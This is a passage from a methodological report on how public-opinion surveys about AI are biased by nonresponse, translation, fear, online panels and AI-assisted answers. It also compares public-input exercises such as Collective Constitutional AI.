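| Response rate | Approval among everyone | Approval among non-responders needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% to 82% | 20% |
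| 17% | 12% to 95% | 46% |
| 6% | 4% to 98% | 49% |
| 3% | 2% to 99% | 49% |

With a response rate of 3%, whether a majority approves depends almost entirely on the people who didn't answer. If their approval rate differs from the respondents' weighted rate by 10 points, the survey's estimate is off by 9.7 points.

In practice, the differences are often smaller than these limits allow. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva pooled 59 studies in 2008 and found that a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of its bias. The bias varied more between questions in the same survey than between surveys. For example, in a 2012 Pew study, a phone poll with a 9% response rate came close to government figures on many traits, but 55% of its respondents had done volunteer work in the past year, compared with 27% in a government survey with a much higher response rate. A low response rate may therefore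 bias answers about civic duty much more than answers about income.

Questions about AI may be vulnerable in a similar way. Gault reports that in Gallup's poll, people who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel more positive about it. If heavy users are also more willing to answer a survey about AI, the results will be too favorable. General-purpose polls such as Gallup's are less exposed to this bias because people agree to take part before they learn that some of the questions are about AI. An invitation to "help shape the future of AI" makes the bias more likely.

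### "Don't know"

A "don't know" answer leaves the same gap in a question's results as an unanswered phone call. When Pew asked whether AI made people feel concerned or excited, 26% of Indians, 20% of both Turks and Nigerians, and 16% of Israelis gave no answer.

Pollsters can include people who don't choose an answer in the total or drop them. Pew includes them and reports that 39% of Indians are equally concerned and excited about AI. Dropping them would turn this into a majority of 53% (39 ÷ 74) and raise the share who are mainly concerned from 19% to 26%. If everyone had chosen an answer, the mainly concerned share could be anywhere from 19% to 45%.

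Dropping people who don't answer a question assumes that they would have answered like everyone else, which is doubtful. Poushter and colleagues found that in at least ten countries, adults over 50 were less likely than those under 35 to answer the question about concern. In several countries, the same was true of people with less education and people who are online less often. These groups tend to be more worried about AI, so dropping non-respondents probably understates concern.

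Israel is a useful test because it was one of only two countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, by 29% to 21%. Among Israelis over 50, 15% were mainly excited and 29% mainly concerned. If the 16% of all Israeli respondents who gave no answer felt the same way as those over 50, excitement would still lead, but by about 6 points instead of 8. To erase the lead, at least half of those who gave no answer would have to be mainly concerned, or three-quarters if all the rest were mainly excited.

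The share of "don't knows" also depends on whether the question offers that answer. Pew's question about concern did not, and only 1% of Japanese respondents did not choose one of the three feelings. Its questions about trust in regulators ended with "or are you not sure?", and 21% of Japanese respondents were unsure about their own government and 37% about the European Union. Regulation is a harder subject, but the size of the jump suggests that some people without a firm view pick an answer when "not sure" isn't offered. In India, by contrast, a quarter gave no answer about their feelings, but only 6% gave none about whether they trusted India to regulate AI.

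Some published figures make it hard to tell who had no opinion. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports a 2021 poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries, in which 39% expected AI to mostly help people in their country and 28% expected it to mostly harm them. The remaining third gave some other answer or none. If they are excluded, the share expecting AI to help rises from 39% to 58%. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* combines neutral and "don't know" answers, which made up 41% to 45% of responses in five European countries. But a neutral answer is an opinion, and may come from someone who has thought about AI and sees equal good and bad in it.

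### Questions for people who barely know AI

Gallup tried to reduce empty answers by testing its draft questions. Lau and Nugroho describe interviews in late 2025 with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including some who didn't use AI. Local interviewers asked them how they understood each question and arrived at their answers.

Participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI as computers doing things that usually take human thought confused people more than it helped. Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and with the names of tools that people in each country would recognize. It also dropped a question that forced a choice between hope and worry, after participants resisted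 choosing. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried".

Naming local tools makes the question easier to understand but makes answers harder to compare across countries. If one country's examples include a popular homework helper and another's include a chatbot in the middle of a scandal, respondents in the two countries are judging different things. Gallup plans to check during fieldwork whether its definition produces comparable answers.

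Many participants who had heard of AI but never used it gave reasoned opinions, which is a good reason to include such people in surveys of how AI should behave. But 48 interviews average only 12 per country. If 5% of a country's adults misread a question, a random sample of 12 has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including none of them. Tests of this size can find common misunderstandings but give poor estimates of how common they are.

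Leaving out people who haven't heard of AI affects some countries' results more than others. In Pew's data, 46% of Indians and 90% of Dutch people had heard at least a little about AI. Suppose 60% of the aware people in each country want chatbots to refuse medical diagnoses. A survey with Gallup's filter would report 60% for both countries, but that is 28% of all adults in India and 54% in the Netherlands. If the unaware people could form a view, the true figure might be as high as 82% in India but no more than 64% in the Netherlands.

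The filter can also create false trends. Suppose 40% of a country has heard of AI, and 70% of those people approve of a rule. Two years later, awareness has reached 80%, and half of the newly aware people approve. Reported approval drops from 70% to 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### The same question in another language

Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164 living languages, and Our World in Data's *Living languages* gives more than 7,000 for the catalog's 2026 edition. More than half of the world's people speak just 23 of them, so a survey's first translations add far more people than later ones. UNDP's survey used 36 languages. The World Values Survey requires a translation for any language that at least 15% of the population speaks, a rule that can leave out many people in a country with dozens of small languages. UNDP's *The words that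 change lives* (2026) describes prison literacy classes in Benin that are taught in French, the official language, and in Fon, Yoruba, Fulfulde and Baatonum. A survey in French alone would miss many of the people who need such classes.

In the traditional procedure, one person translates the questionnaire and a second, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. The team then compares the two English versions. This catches omissions and gross errors, but it can miss a bad translation. Suppose the original asks whether AI will "eventually" make medical decisions, and the Spanish translator carelessly writes *eventualmente*, which usually means "possibly" or "occasionally". If the back translator makes the same mistake and writes "eventually", the two English versions will match. The European Social Survey therefore has two people translate independently and a group review the differences,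 then tests the translation on ordinary speakers.

Even a well-translated question can use a concept that makes little sense locally. Tahaei and colleagues concluded that public surveys about AI tend to embed Western knowledge and values, including in how they present ethical concepts. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage, and 11 had no author from the countries they studied.

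Statisticians can test whether a set of questions measures the same thing in two languages. They treat each answer as

answer = a + b × opinion + noise

where the opinion is what the survey is trying to measure, b is how strongly the answer responds to it, and a is the answer's starting level. They check first that the same questions go together in both languages, so that people who want a chatbot to be careful about medicine also tend to want it careful about law. They then check that b is the same for each question, and finally that a is. A survey has to pass all three tests, known as configural, metric and scalar invariance, before anyone can safely compare national averages.

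Suppose a question about how cautious a chatbot should be has b = 0.8 in both languages, but a = 1 in the first and a = 2 in the second. People whose real opinion is 5 will average 5 in the first language and 6 in the second, so a team would report a national difference that doesn't exist. But if young people's opinion is 4 and old people's is 6, the gap between them is 1.6 in either language, so the same problem can distort comparisons between countries without affecting comparisons within them.

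These tests need several questions about the same subject, and Pew asked only one about concern over AI. Its other results allow a rough check on one common problem, a general tendency to agree. In India, 71% have "a lot" of trust in their own country to regulate AI, compared with 8% of Americans. If Indians gave enthusiastic answers to everything, they would also report a lot of trust in other regulators, but only 8% do for China. The difference between India and the United States therefore probably reflects more than a tendency to agree, although its exact size is uncertain.

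Another method asks all respondents to rate the same examples. Gary King and colleagues reported in 2004 that Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted out a ruling party and Chinese citizens had no such choice. Both groups also rated fictional people with more or less political influence. Relative to their ratings of those people, Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than Mexican respondents did. A survey about AI could similarly ask respondents to rate how cautious a few sample replies are before asking how cautious a chatbot should be.

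People's circumstances can affect their answers even when a question is worded well. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist, told Gault that negative feelings about AI in Egypt and Palestine might partly reflect stress and worry that people there already felt. Gallup can't tell from its data how much of the negativity is about AI itself.

### Moral judgments in a second language

Some respondents take a survey in a language they understand but didn't grow up with, which seems to affect moral judgments in particular. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues gave people the footbridge version of the trolley problem, which asks whether they would push a man to his death to save five others. They randomly assigned participants to read it in their native language or in a foreign language they had studied. In the first experiment, 20% said they would push the man when reading in their native language,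 compared with 33% in the foreign language. In a second experiment, with Spanish and English speakers, the figures were 18% and 44%. When saving the five required only pulling a switch, about 80% said they would do it in either language.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that people who choose to answer in English have different morals. Carelessness is also unlikely, since it should have affected the switch case too. The usual account is that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to harming someone directly. Later experiments have generally found a smaller effect, and it seems to fade in people who use the second language often.

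OpenAI recruited in 19 countries but required participants to read English. The Moral Machine was available in ten languages, so some of its visitors also had to answer in a second language. If half of a sample answers in a second language and the effect is as large as in Costa's first experiment, support for pushing the man would be 26.5% instead of 20%. The risk of such a shift is greatest for rules that weigh a good overall result against a wrong done to a person, such as whether an AI may deceive a user for the user's own good. Many rules for chatbots involve no such conflict, and answers about them may not change at all.

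If people will encounter a default in their own language, it makes sense to ask them about it in that language. Their answers won't obviously be better than those they would give in a foreign language, since the calmer judgments people make in a foreign language could also be wiser.

### Fear, interviewers and censors

People who understand a question may still hide their true answer. A common way to detect this is the "list experiment", in which researchers randomly split a sample in half. One half sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit or deny agreeing with the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement.

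Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in an online survey in China, published in 2019. On four measures of support for the regime, support was about 25 percentage points higher when respondents were asked directly than when they were given lists. Careless counting may explain some of that gap, but it is too large to ignore. Questions about AI can be just as sensitive, since asking whether a chatbot should be free to criticize national leaders is close to asking whether people should be.

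Whether people answer a question can also depend on their politics. When Pew asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI, those who didn't support the governing party were less likely to answer in a handful of countries. Poushter and colleagues don't establish why, and lack of interest is as possible as fear. Either way, the difference distorts the result. Suppose a country is evenly split between supporters, 80% of whom trust the government on AI, and opponents, 30% of whom do. True trust is 55%. If 90% of supporters and 60% of opponents answer, regardless of their view on AI, excluding the people who didn't answer gives 60% and keeping them in the total gives 45%. Weighting the answers by party support would recover the 55%.

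Answers can also depend on who asks the questions. In an experiment with about 1,200 women in Cairo, Lisa Blaydes and Rachel Gillum found that Muslim women tended to present themselves as more religious when the interviewer wore a headscarf. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, while the agencies' results for the white majority showed no such gap. They also warn that discriminatory questions may scare off members of some groups, which weighting can't fully correct.

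Interviewers reduce precision too, because people who talk to the same interviewer tend to give slightly more similar answers. If 40 interviewers do 25 interviews each and the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer is 0.02, the 1,000 interviews are only as precise as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.02), or about 676, independent ones.

Governments can also prevent a question from being asked. Chinese rules from 2004 require foreign organizations to work through a licensed Chinese firm and to get official approval for social surveys. A team may have to drop its most sensitive questions or leave China out. If it drops a question only in China, the "global" average for that question excludes about 17% of the world's people, including many of those under the strictest rules on what a chatbot can tell them.

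### What the remedies cost

Most of these problems have a remedy, and the price is often a smaller or less precise sample.

| Remedy | Problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paying respondents | Refusals | $5 to $20 each in Pew's American panel, or $25,000 to $100,000 for 5,023 people |
| Phone interviews for people who are not online | Internet access | Up to six calls per person; Pew did 181 of its 5,023 interviews this way |
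| Interviewers or recordings that read questions aloud | Literacy | Trained staff or a new recording for every language |
| Test interviews in each language | Translation | 432 interviews for 36 languages, at Gallup's average of 12 per country |
| Pursuing a random part of the non-responders | Refusals | An effective sample of 455 instead of 600 in the example below |
| List experiments | Fear | About 16 times as many respondents for the same precision |

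A list experiment's estimate comes from comparing two groups' averages. With 1,000 respondents and an evenly divided public, a direct question has a margin of error of about 3 points. A list experiment on the same 1,000 people has a margin of about 12 points if the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1. Reducing that margin to 3 points would require about 16 times as many respondents. List experiments are therefore better for checking whether fear distorts a result than for replacing every sensitive question.

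Following up with non-responders is usually a better trade-off. Suppose a team invites 1,000 people to a survey and 600 answer. Of those 600, 70% approve of a rule, but only 50% of the other 400 do. True approval is therefore 62%, and the survey's estimate is 8 points too high. The team then picks 100 of the 400 at random and sends its best interviewers to them. If all 100 answer, counting each of them four times removes the bias. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size falls from 600 to 1,000² ÷ (600 + 100 × 16), or about 455, and the margin of error grows from about 3.7 points to 4.5.

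Some of the 100 will refuse again. If half do, the share of people the team knows nothing about still falls from 40% to 20%, and the range of possible values for true approval narrows from 40 points to 20, apart from sampling error. Having a language model simulate the missing respondents would be much cheaper, but it would add no answers from the people themselves.

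## Paid online panels

Developers who want public input usually buy survey responses from a company that has a panel, a list of people willing to take surveys for money. They rarely pay for home visits or for test interviews in every language. Huang and colleagues recruited their 1,002 American participants through such a company, and Global Dialogues, a recurring international survey about AI, also recruits through a panel.

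### How a panel fills a survey

The sampling frame is the panel's membership. Members typically join by clicking an advertisement, following a link from a partner site or signing up on their own, so the frame itself is an opt-in sample. Pew instead recruits its American panel from randomly chosen addresses. Prolific, a platform popular among researchers, has an active American pool of 101,954 people, or about one in 2,600 adults, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Some companies survey only their own members. Others run marketplaces that pass a survey on to the members of many panels, which can make it hard for the buyer to know where a respondent came from.

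Prolific's "Representative Sample" option sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, but every participant still comes from Prolific's own pool. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which advises against claiming "representativeness" for volunteer panels and calls a margin of sampling error for them misleading. Pew Research Center states the result of its American comparison in the title of *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

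### Raking, with two traits

Quotas leave some imbalances, which panel companies usually correct by raking, also known as rim weighting. Raking adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait, then on the next, and repeats until all the totals fit. It requires only the population totals for each trait, while post-stratification into cells, as in the Moral Machine's 300 groups, requires the number of people with each combination of traits.

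Suppose a panel supplies 1,000 people, of whom 60% are under 50 and 60% have a degree. In the population, 50% are under 50 and 40% have a degree.

| Group | Respondents | After matching age | After matching education | Final total | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 400 | 333 | 229 | 241 | 0.60 |
| Under 50, no degree | 200 | 167 | 240 | 259 | 1.29 |
| 50 or over, degree | 200 | 250 | 171 | 159 | 0.79 |
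| 50 or over, no degree | 200 | 250 | 360 | 341 | 1.71 |

The first step multiplies the younger groups by 500 ÷ 600 and the older ones by 500 ÷ 400. The second multiplies graduates by 400 ÷ 583 and everyone else by 600 ÷ 417. This leaves 469 younger people instead of 500, so the procedure adjusts for age again. After a second round, every total is within one person of its target.

If support for a rule is 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% in the four groups, raking raises the overall estimate from 54% to 59.4%. It also reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 841, by Kish's formula.

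Raking takes the relationship between the traits from the sample. In the example, 48% of younger people and 32% of older people have degrees after raking. If the true figure were 40% for both, the totals would still match, but the correct result would be 59.0%, less than half a point from the raked estimate. A larger danger, as with the Moral Machine's reweighting, is that panel members differ from other people of the same age and education.

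### Two panels, two answers

The Sentience Institute, an American research group that has surveyed attitudes to AI since 2021, tested for this problem directly. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same questionnaire to two samples of American adults in November and December 2024. One sample had 1,099 people from panels led by Ipsos, and the other had 1,510 people from Prolific, recruited using its "Representative Sample" option.

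The samples looked alike on age and sex, but much less so on other traits.

| Trait | Census | Ipsos-led | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 38% | 39% | 37% |
| Female | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| Less than high school | 8% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | – | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | – | 29% | 64% |

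After weighting, the two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific respondents showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. In the Ipsos-led sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific.

Many of the differences behind the 82% may be modest, because with effective sample sizes of 1,023 and 1,269, a difference of about 4 points on a yes-or-no question is enough for significance. The 9-point difference on the ban, however, is large enough to reverse the apparent trend. Earlier waves of the survey found support of 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. A team that switched to Prolific in 2024 would have reported a fall to 57%, while a team that stayed with the Ipsos-led panels would have reported a rise to 66%.

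Pauketat and colleagues weighted the Ipsos-led sample on six traits but the Prolific sample on only three, which didn't include education or income, so the published weights aren't enough to determine whether demographics explain the gap. They therefore ran a second analysis, a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which estimates how strongly each trait is associated with people's answers, then calculates how large a gap the different mix of traits would produce by itself. The traits included age, sex, income, politics, exposure to AI and experience with it.

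| Index | Ipsos-led | Prolific | Share of the gap that measured traits explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in AI | 45.61 | 40.62 | −44% |
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 4% |
| Good treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | −120% |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 8% |
| Activism for sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | −111% |
| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | −40% |

A negative share means the samples' traits predict a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed. On the first index, the Ipsos-led sample scored 5.0 points higher than Prolific's. But Prolific's members had more exposure to AI, which tended to go with higher scores, so the mix of traits predicts a 2.2-point lead for Prolific. Comparing people with the same traits would widen the gap to 7.2 points.

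Correcting for more traits can therefore make a panel's result better or worse, and a team with only one sample can't tell which has happened. On the caution index, probably the closest measure to the ban question, the measured traits explain 8% of the gap. If the same share applied to the ban, correcting for all of those traits would move Prolific's 57% to just under 58%. Something else separates the two groups, such as their reasons for joining a panel or the kinds of studies they usually take. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that screening for Prolific members with little exposure to AI wouldn't reproduce the Ipsos-led results either.

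The 66% figure could still be wrong, because the Ipsos-led sample also came from commercial panels, including Ipsos's own iSay, Dynata and Disqo, and the comparison had no probability sample to check it against. The sample matched the census on more traits, so it deserves somewhat more trust, but its respondents may have been less careful. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared 13,053 respondents and found that samples built on demographic quotas resembled the population better but had less attentive respondents, largely because more of them used phones. Random clicking can't easily explain the gap on the ban, since it would pull support toward 50% instead of raising it to 66%, but a habit of agreeing with whatever the question proposes could.

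### Disagreement within countries

Panels can also supply enough respondents in several languages to study what people want from a chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, used the polling company YouGov to recruit 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race.

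Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for help with a difficult conversation or a wedding toast, and picked the best of four replies to each. Three of the replies usually varied on one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (autonomy and tolerance). Two of these replies were at opposite ends of the scale and one was in the middle. The fourth reply was the default from Meta's model, Llama.

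People's scores varied widely within each country, but the distributions were similar across the five countries. The example about religious jokes showed the same pattern. Part of the spread within countries is probably chance. A person's score on one scale is based on about seven choices, and the main analysis drops every choice of the default reply. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which leaves about three choices per score. With so few, someone with no leaning could easily score far from the middle.

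Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of respondents scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales, which shows that models rarely offer some of the answers that many people would choose. It doesn't show that the other 59% dislike what models write, because the count leaves out choices of Llama's own reply, which ranged from 35% of choices in India to 61% in the United States.

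A preference dataset has a second frame, the list of replies that people can choose from, and even a good sample of people can't express a preference for a reply that isn't on it. On these requests, sets of four independently generated replies contained a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values together raised this to 60%.

The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons. A data-labeling company hired the 3,603 raters, a different group from YouGov's 15,000, at $28 to $90 an hour. The team wanted the raters in each country to resemble that country's generative AI users, but could not find enough willing people in the right groups. In India, 69% of the raters were men, 74% were under 35 and 82% had finished a degree. All raters had to know some English because the instructions were in English.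 Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software.

After a second round of hiring, Zhang and colleagues selected 2,215 raters who roughly matched their target populations on age, gender and ethnicity, the same traits used to balance the earlier PRISM dataset. They gave up on balancing education, and even in the balanced Indian group, 74% had a degree. They warn against calling these groups fully representative.

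### Seven countries from one panel company

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, all through panels from the company Dynata. They set quotas for age, gender and education, and Dynata raked the results on the same three traits.

Respondents in every country wanted AI regulated, with average agreement of 5.28 on a seven-point scale. They then compared nine pairs of hypothetical regulations, which varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, which reduces this difference. When the aims differed, respondents chose safety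 roughly 60% of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

Countries differed more on the last two questions. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China, where it fell just short of statistical significance. About 2,000 people responded in each country, with an average weight of 1, so the pooled result counts each country about equally. India and China have nearly four-fifths of the seven countries' population, so weighting by population would presumably shrink the 12-point gap.

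The weights also show how far each panel was from its target. If the weights average 1 and have standard deviation s, Kish's formula becomes n ÷ (1 + s²), which gives the effective sample sizes in the table.

| Country | Respondents | Low education | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Failed attention check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,066 | 9.7% | 4.2 | 1,176 | 42% |
| China | 2,036 | 14.6% | 2.1 | 1,925 | 31% |
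| Germany | 2,010 | 11.9% | 1.5 | 1,960 | 40% |
| India | 2,060 | 5.2% | 17.4 | 307 | 53% |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 3.8% | 16.4 | 306 | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 3.0% | 16.4 | 444 | 38% |
| United States | 2,012 | 7.3% | 1.9 | 1,911 | 43% |

The Indian sample had about 107 people with low education. If nearly all the variation in India's weights comes from education, these people had an average weight of about 11 and made up more than half of the country's result. They represent hundreds of millions of adults, most of whom have probably never joined an online panel or compared regulations on a screen. South Africa's sample similarly depends on about 77 people. Brazil's panel needed much less correction, though the gap between Ipsos's and Pew's results suggests that online samples there are also unusually familiar with AI.

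Matching on education doesn't remove the problem. YouGov's Indian sample met its target for education, yet half its members chose to take the survey in English, which only about a tenth of Indians reported speaking in the 2011 census. Panels in India and South Africa seem to represent online, fairly well-educated adults reasonably well but everybody else poorly. Brazil's panels are probably somewhere in between.

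Lundgren and Tallberg reran the analysis without weights, and then with only the 61% of respondents who passed a demanding attention check. The direction of the main preferences didn't change in either rerun, so careless answers and the shortage of less educated people probably didn't produce the results. But both reruns use the same panel members, so they can't show what people outside the panels think.

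### Answers written by AI

Even a well-balanced panel gives poor data if its members have a chatbot answer for them. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that could complete surveys and pass the usual quality checks. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this doesn't show agents can maintain accounts on a real panel, and that people who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem. Two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

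The best evidence on the second problem comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who used ChatGPT histories rather than self-reports or detection software. They studied 408 Prolific members in the United States, Britain and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched their histories by time to 712,930 survey submissions. Although 68% of these members had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it for only 1% of submissions, and that share had not risen in more than three years. The top 5% of members accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

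The true rate could be higher, since three-quarters of these people also used other AI services, whose histories the team did not collect. The rate across the whole platform could also be lower, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users. In a separate survey of 2,500 members, 11% said they had used AI on a study when asked directly. The estimate from a list experiment was 14%, so embarrassment seems to cause little underreporting.

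Assisted submissions making up 1% of the total can shift a percentage by at most 1 point, by the same arithmetic as for coverage error. But 55% of them included help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference, which is what surveys of AI norms try to measure. If chatbots supply answers from the narrow range of values that Zhang and colleagues found, models trained on the data would partly learn from other models. Community Alignment removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks.

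Suspected AI use differs greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones in mid-2025 and looked for open-ended answers written with AI. They suspected fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific of using it, but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid tasks. Open-ended questions invite more AI use than most, which is one reason their Prolific figure can exceed 1%.

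Estimates of how many respondents are fully automated vary more. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform, and the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of chatbots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

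The two studies used different tests and may have covered different platforms. Failing a test also doesn't prove that a respondent is a machine. People taking surveys at home are probably more distracted than people in a room with a researcher, so the 2.4% may understate false alarms. The lower estimate is also open to doubt because Prolific funded the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents in a trial and none of the 124 completed by humans. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, enough to account for every flag outside Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the detector.

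Other checks work less well:

- **Ordinary attention checks** ask respondents to pick a particular answer, which language models do easily.
- **Free-text detectors** miss a great deal. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for written answers doesn't screen.
- **Keystroke records** are more useful. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be a fairly reliable sign, though people also paste their own words.
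- **Asking people not to use AI** seemed to work on Prolific, where the researchers found no suspected use after such a request. They had only 50 people in that group.
- **Blocking copy and paste** reduced suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk but made the answers worse.

Researchers also have to act on the AI use they find. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies where the researchers had explicitly banned AI and had decided whether to pay. The researchers approved and paid for all 60.

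Careless or dishonest humans may be a bigger problem than AI agents or people answering with AI help. Gordon and colleagues found that human data quality differed between types of platform by several times more than the effect of agents or AI help. Companies' own panels did best and marketplaces did worst. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an industry of people who take surveys from ineligible countries, some of whom barely speak English. A survey of American views on chatbots would count these people as Americans.

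### What panels do well

Paid online panels appeal to researchers largely because they are fast and cheap. Sehgal and colleagues recruited their 2,500 survey respondents on a single day. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, a fraction of what Pew pays members of its American panel. Researchers can also use panels to find many members of a small group, who are particularly expensive to recruit through random addresses, as Pew Research Center (2023) acknowledges.

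Paid online panels also suit tasks that few people would do for a stranger on the phone. YouGov's respondents read 80 chatbot replies each. Community Alignment's raters completed ten training tasks and then made a median of 67 comparisons. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only the careful respondents back for the main one. This should produce better answers, but it adds another stage at which people drop out, and those who remain may be more educated than those who started.

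Paid panels are easiest to defend when they are used to compare experimental conditions. If a computer randomly assigns people to versions of a question, the groups contain the same kinds of people on average, even if the panel is unrepresentative. In the Dynata study, people chose whichever regulation came first 55.8% of the time. The computer had also shuffled the proposals, so this habit, which could have distorted the results, affected safety and innovation equally.

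As with the Moral Machine, an experiment's result applies to the public only if people outside the sample respond in the same way. Suppose a warning about sentient AI raises support for a ban by 10 points among people who have never talked to an AI and by 2 points among those who have. With the shares that Pauketat and colleagues found, the warning would seem to raise support by 4.9 points on Prolific and 7.7 in the Ipsos-led sample. Both experiments would correctly find that the warning raises support. The preference for safety may also differ between samples. Lundgren and Tallberg found it to be stronger among people who see AI as risky, and Prolific's members see less risk than people in the Ipsos-led sample, so the same experiment on Prolific would probably find a weaker preference.

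## Alignment assemblies and public-input exercises

Panels like these have supplied most of the participants in exercises where members of the public propose, discuss or vote on rules for how AI should behave. Organizers often call these exercises alignment assemblies. The Collective Intelligence Project ran several in 2023 and 2024. According to its *Global Dialogues*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute promised to take the results into account. The main exercises since 2023 differ in whom they could reach and in what the organizers did with the answers.

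| Exercise | Who could take part | Who did | How organizers combined answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | US panel members who followed news about AI | 1,002 adults | Product of agreement in two opinion groups | A test model with 75 public principles |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Prolific members in about 70 countries | About 1,000 per round | Quotas by world region, votes on open answers | Evaluations and policy advice |
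| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | English readers in 19 countries | About 1,000 | Rankings of replies, compared with the Spec | Some edits to the Spec |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Users of Claude | 80,508 | A model sorted open answers into themes | A published report |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | Samples in four countries | 1,545 | The same questions before and after discussion | Advice to Meta |

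### A constitution by Americans who follow AI

Collective Constitutional AI was meant to represent the views of US adults. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it.

The screening required more than having heard of ChatGPT. To take part, people had to select generative AI both as a topic they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and as a subject they had read news about in the past four months. Someone who used ChatGPT at work every day but never discussed it with friends or family would not have qualified. The screening therefore probably excluded more than the 42% of adults who had not heard of ChatGPT.

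The two opinion groups have 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094 people rather than the reported 1,002. The paper's average of 34 votes per person is also closer to the average for 1,094 voters (35) than for 1,002 (38). The other 92 people may have started voting without finishing the survey.

The public constitution has 75 principles, and the one Anthropic used for its Claude models at the time had 58. Huang and colleagues found that about half the ideas overlapped. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

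One difference probably comes from the sampling frame. Anthropic's principles included four instructions to avoid offending people with non-Western backgrounds or from less industrialized countries. The participants, all in the United States, voted on a statement that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, but it was not adopted, and none of the 75 resulting principles mentions non-Western cultures. A sample that included Indians and Nigerians might well have kept it.

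### Group-based consensus as a weighting rule

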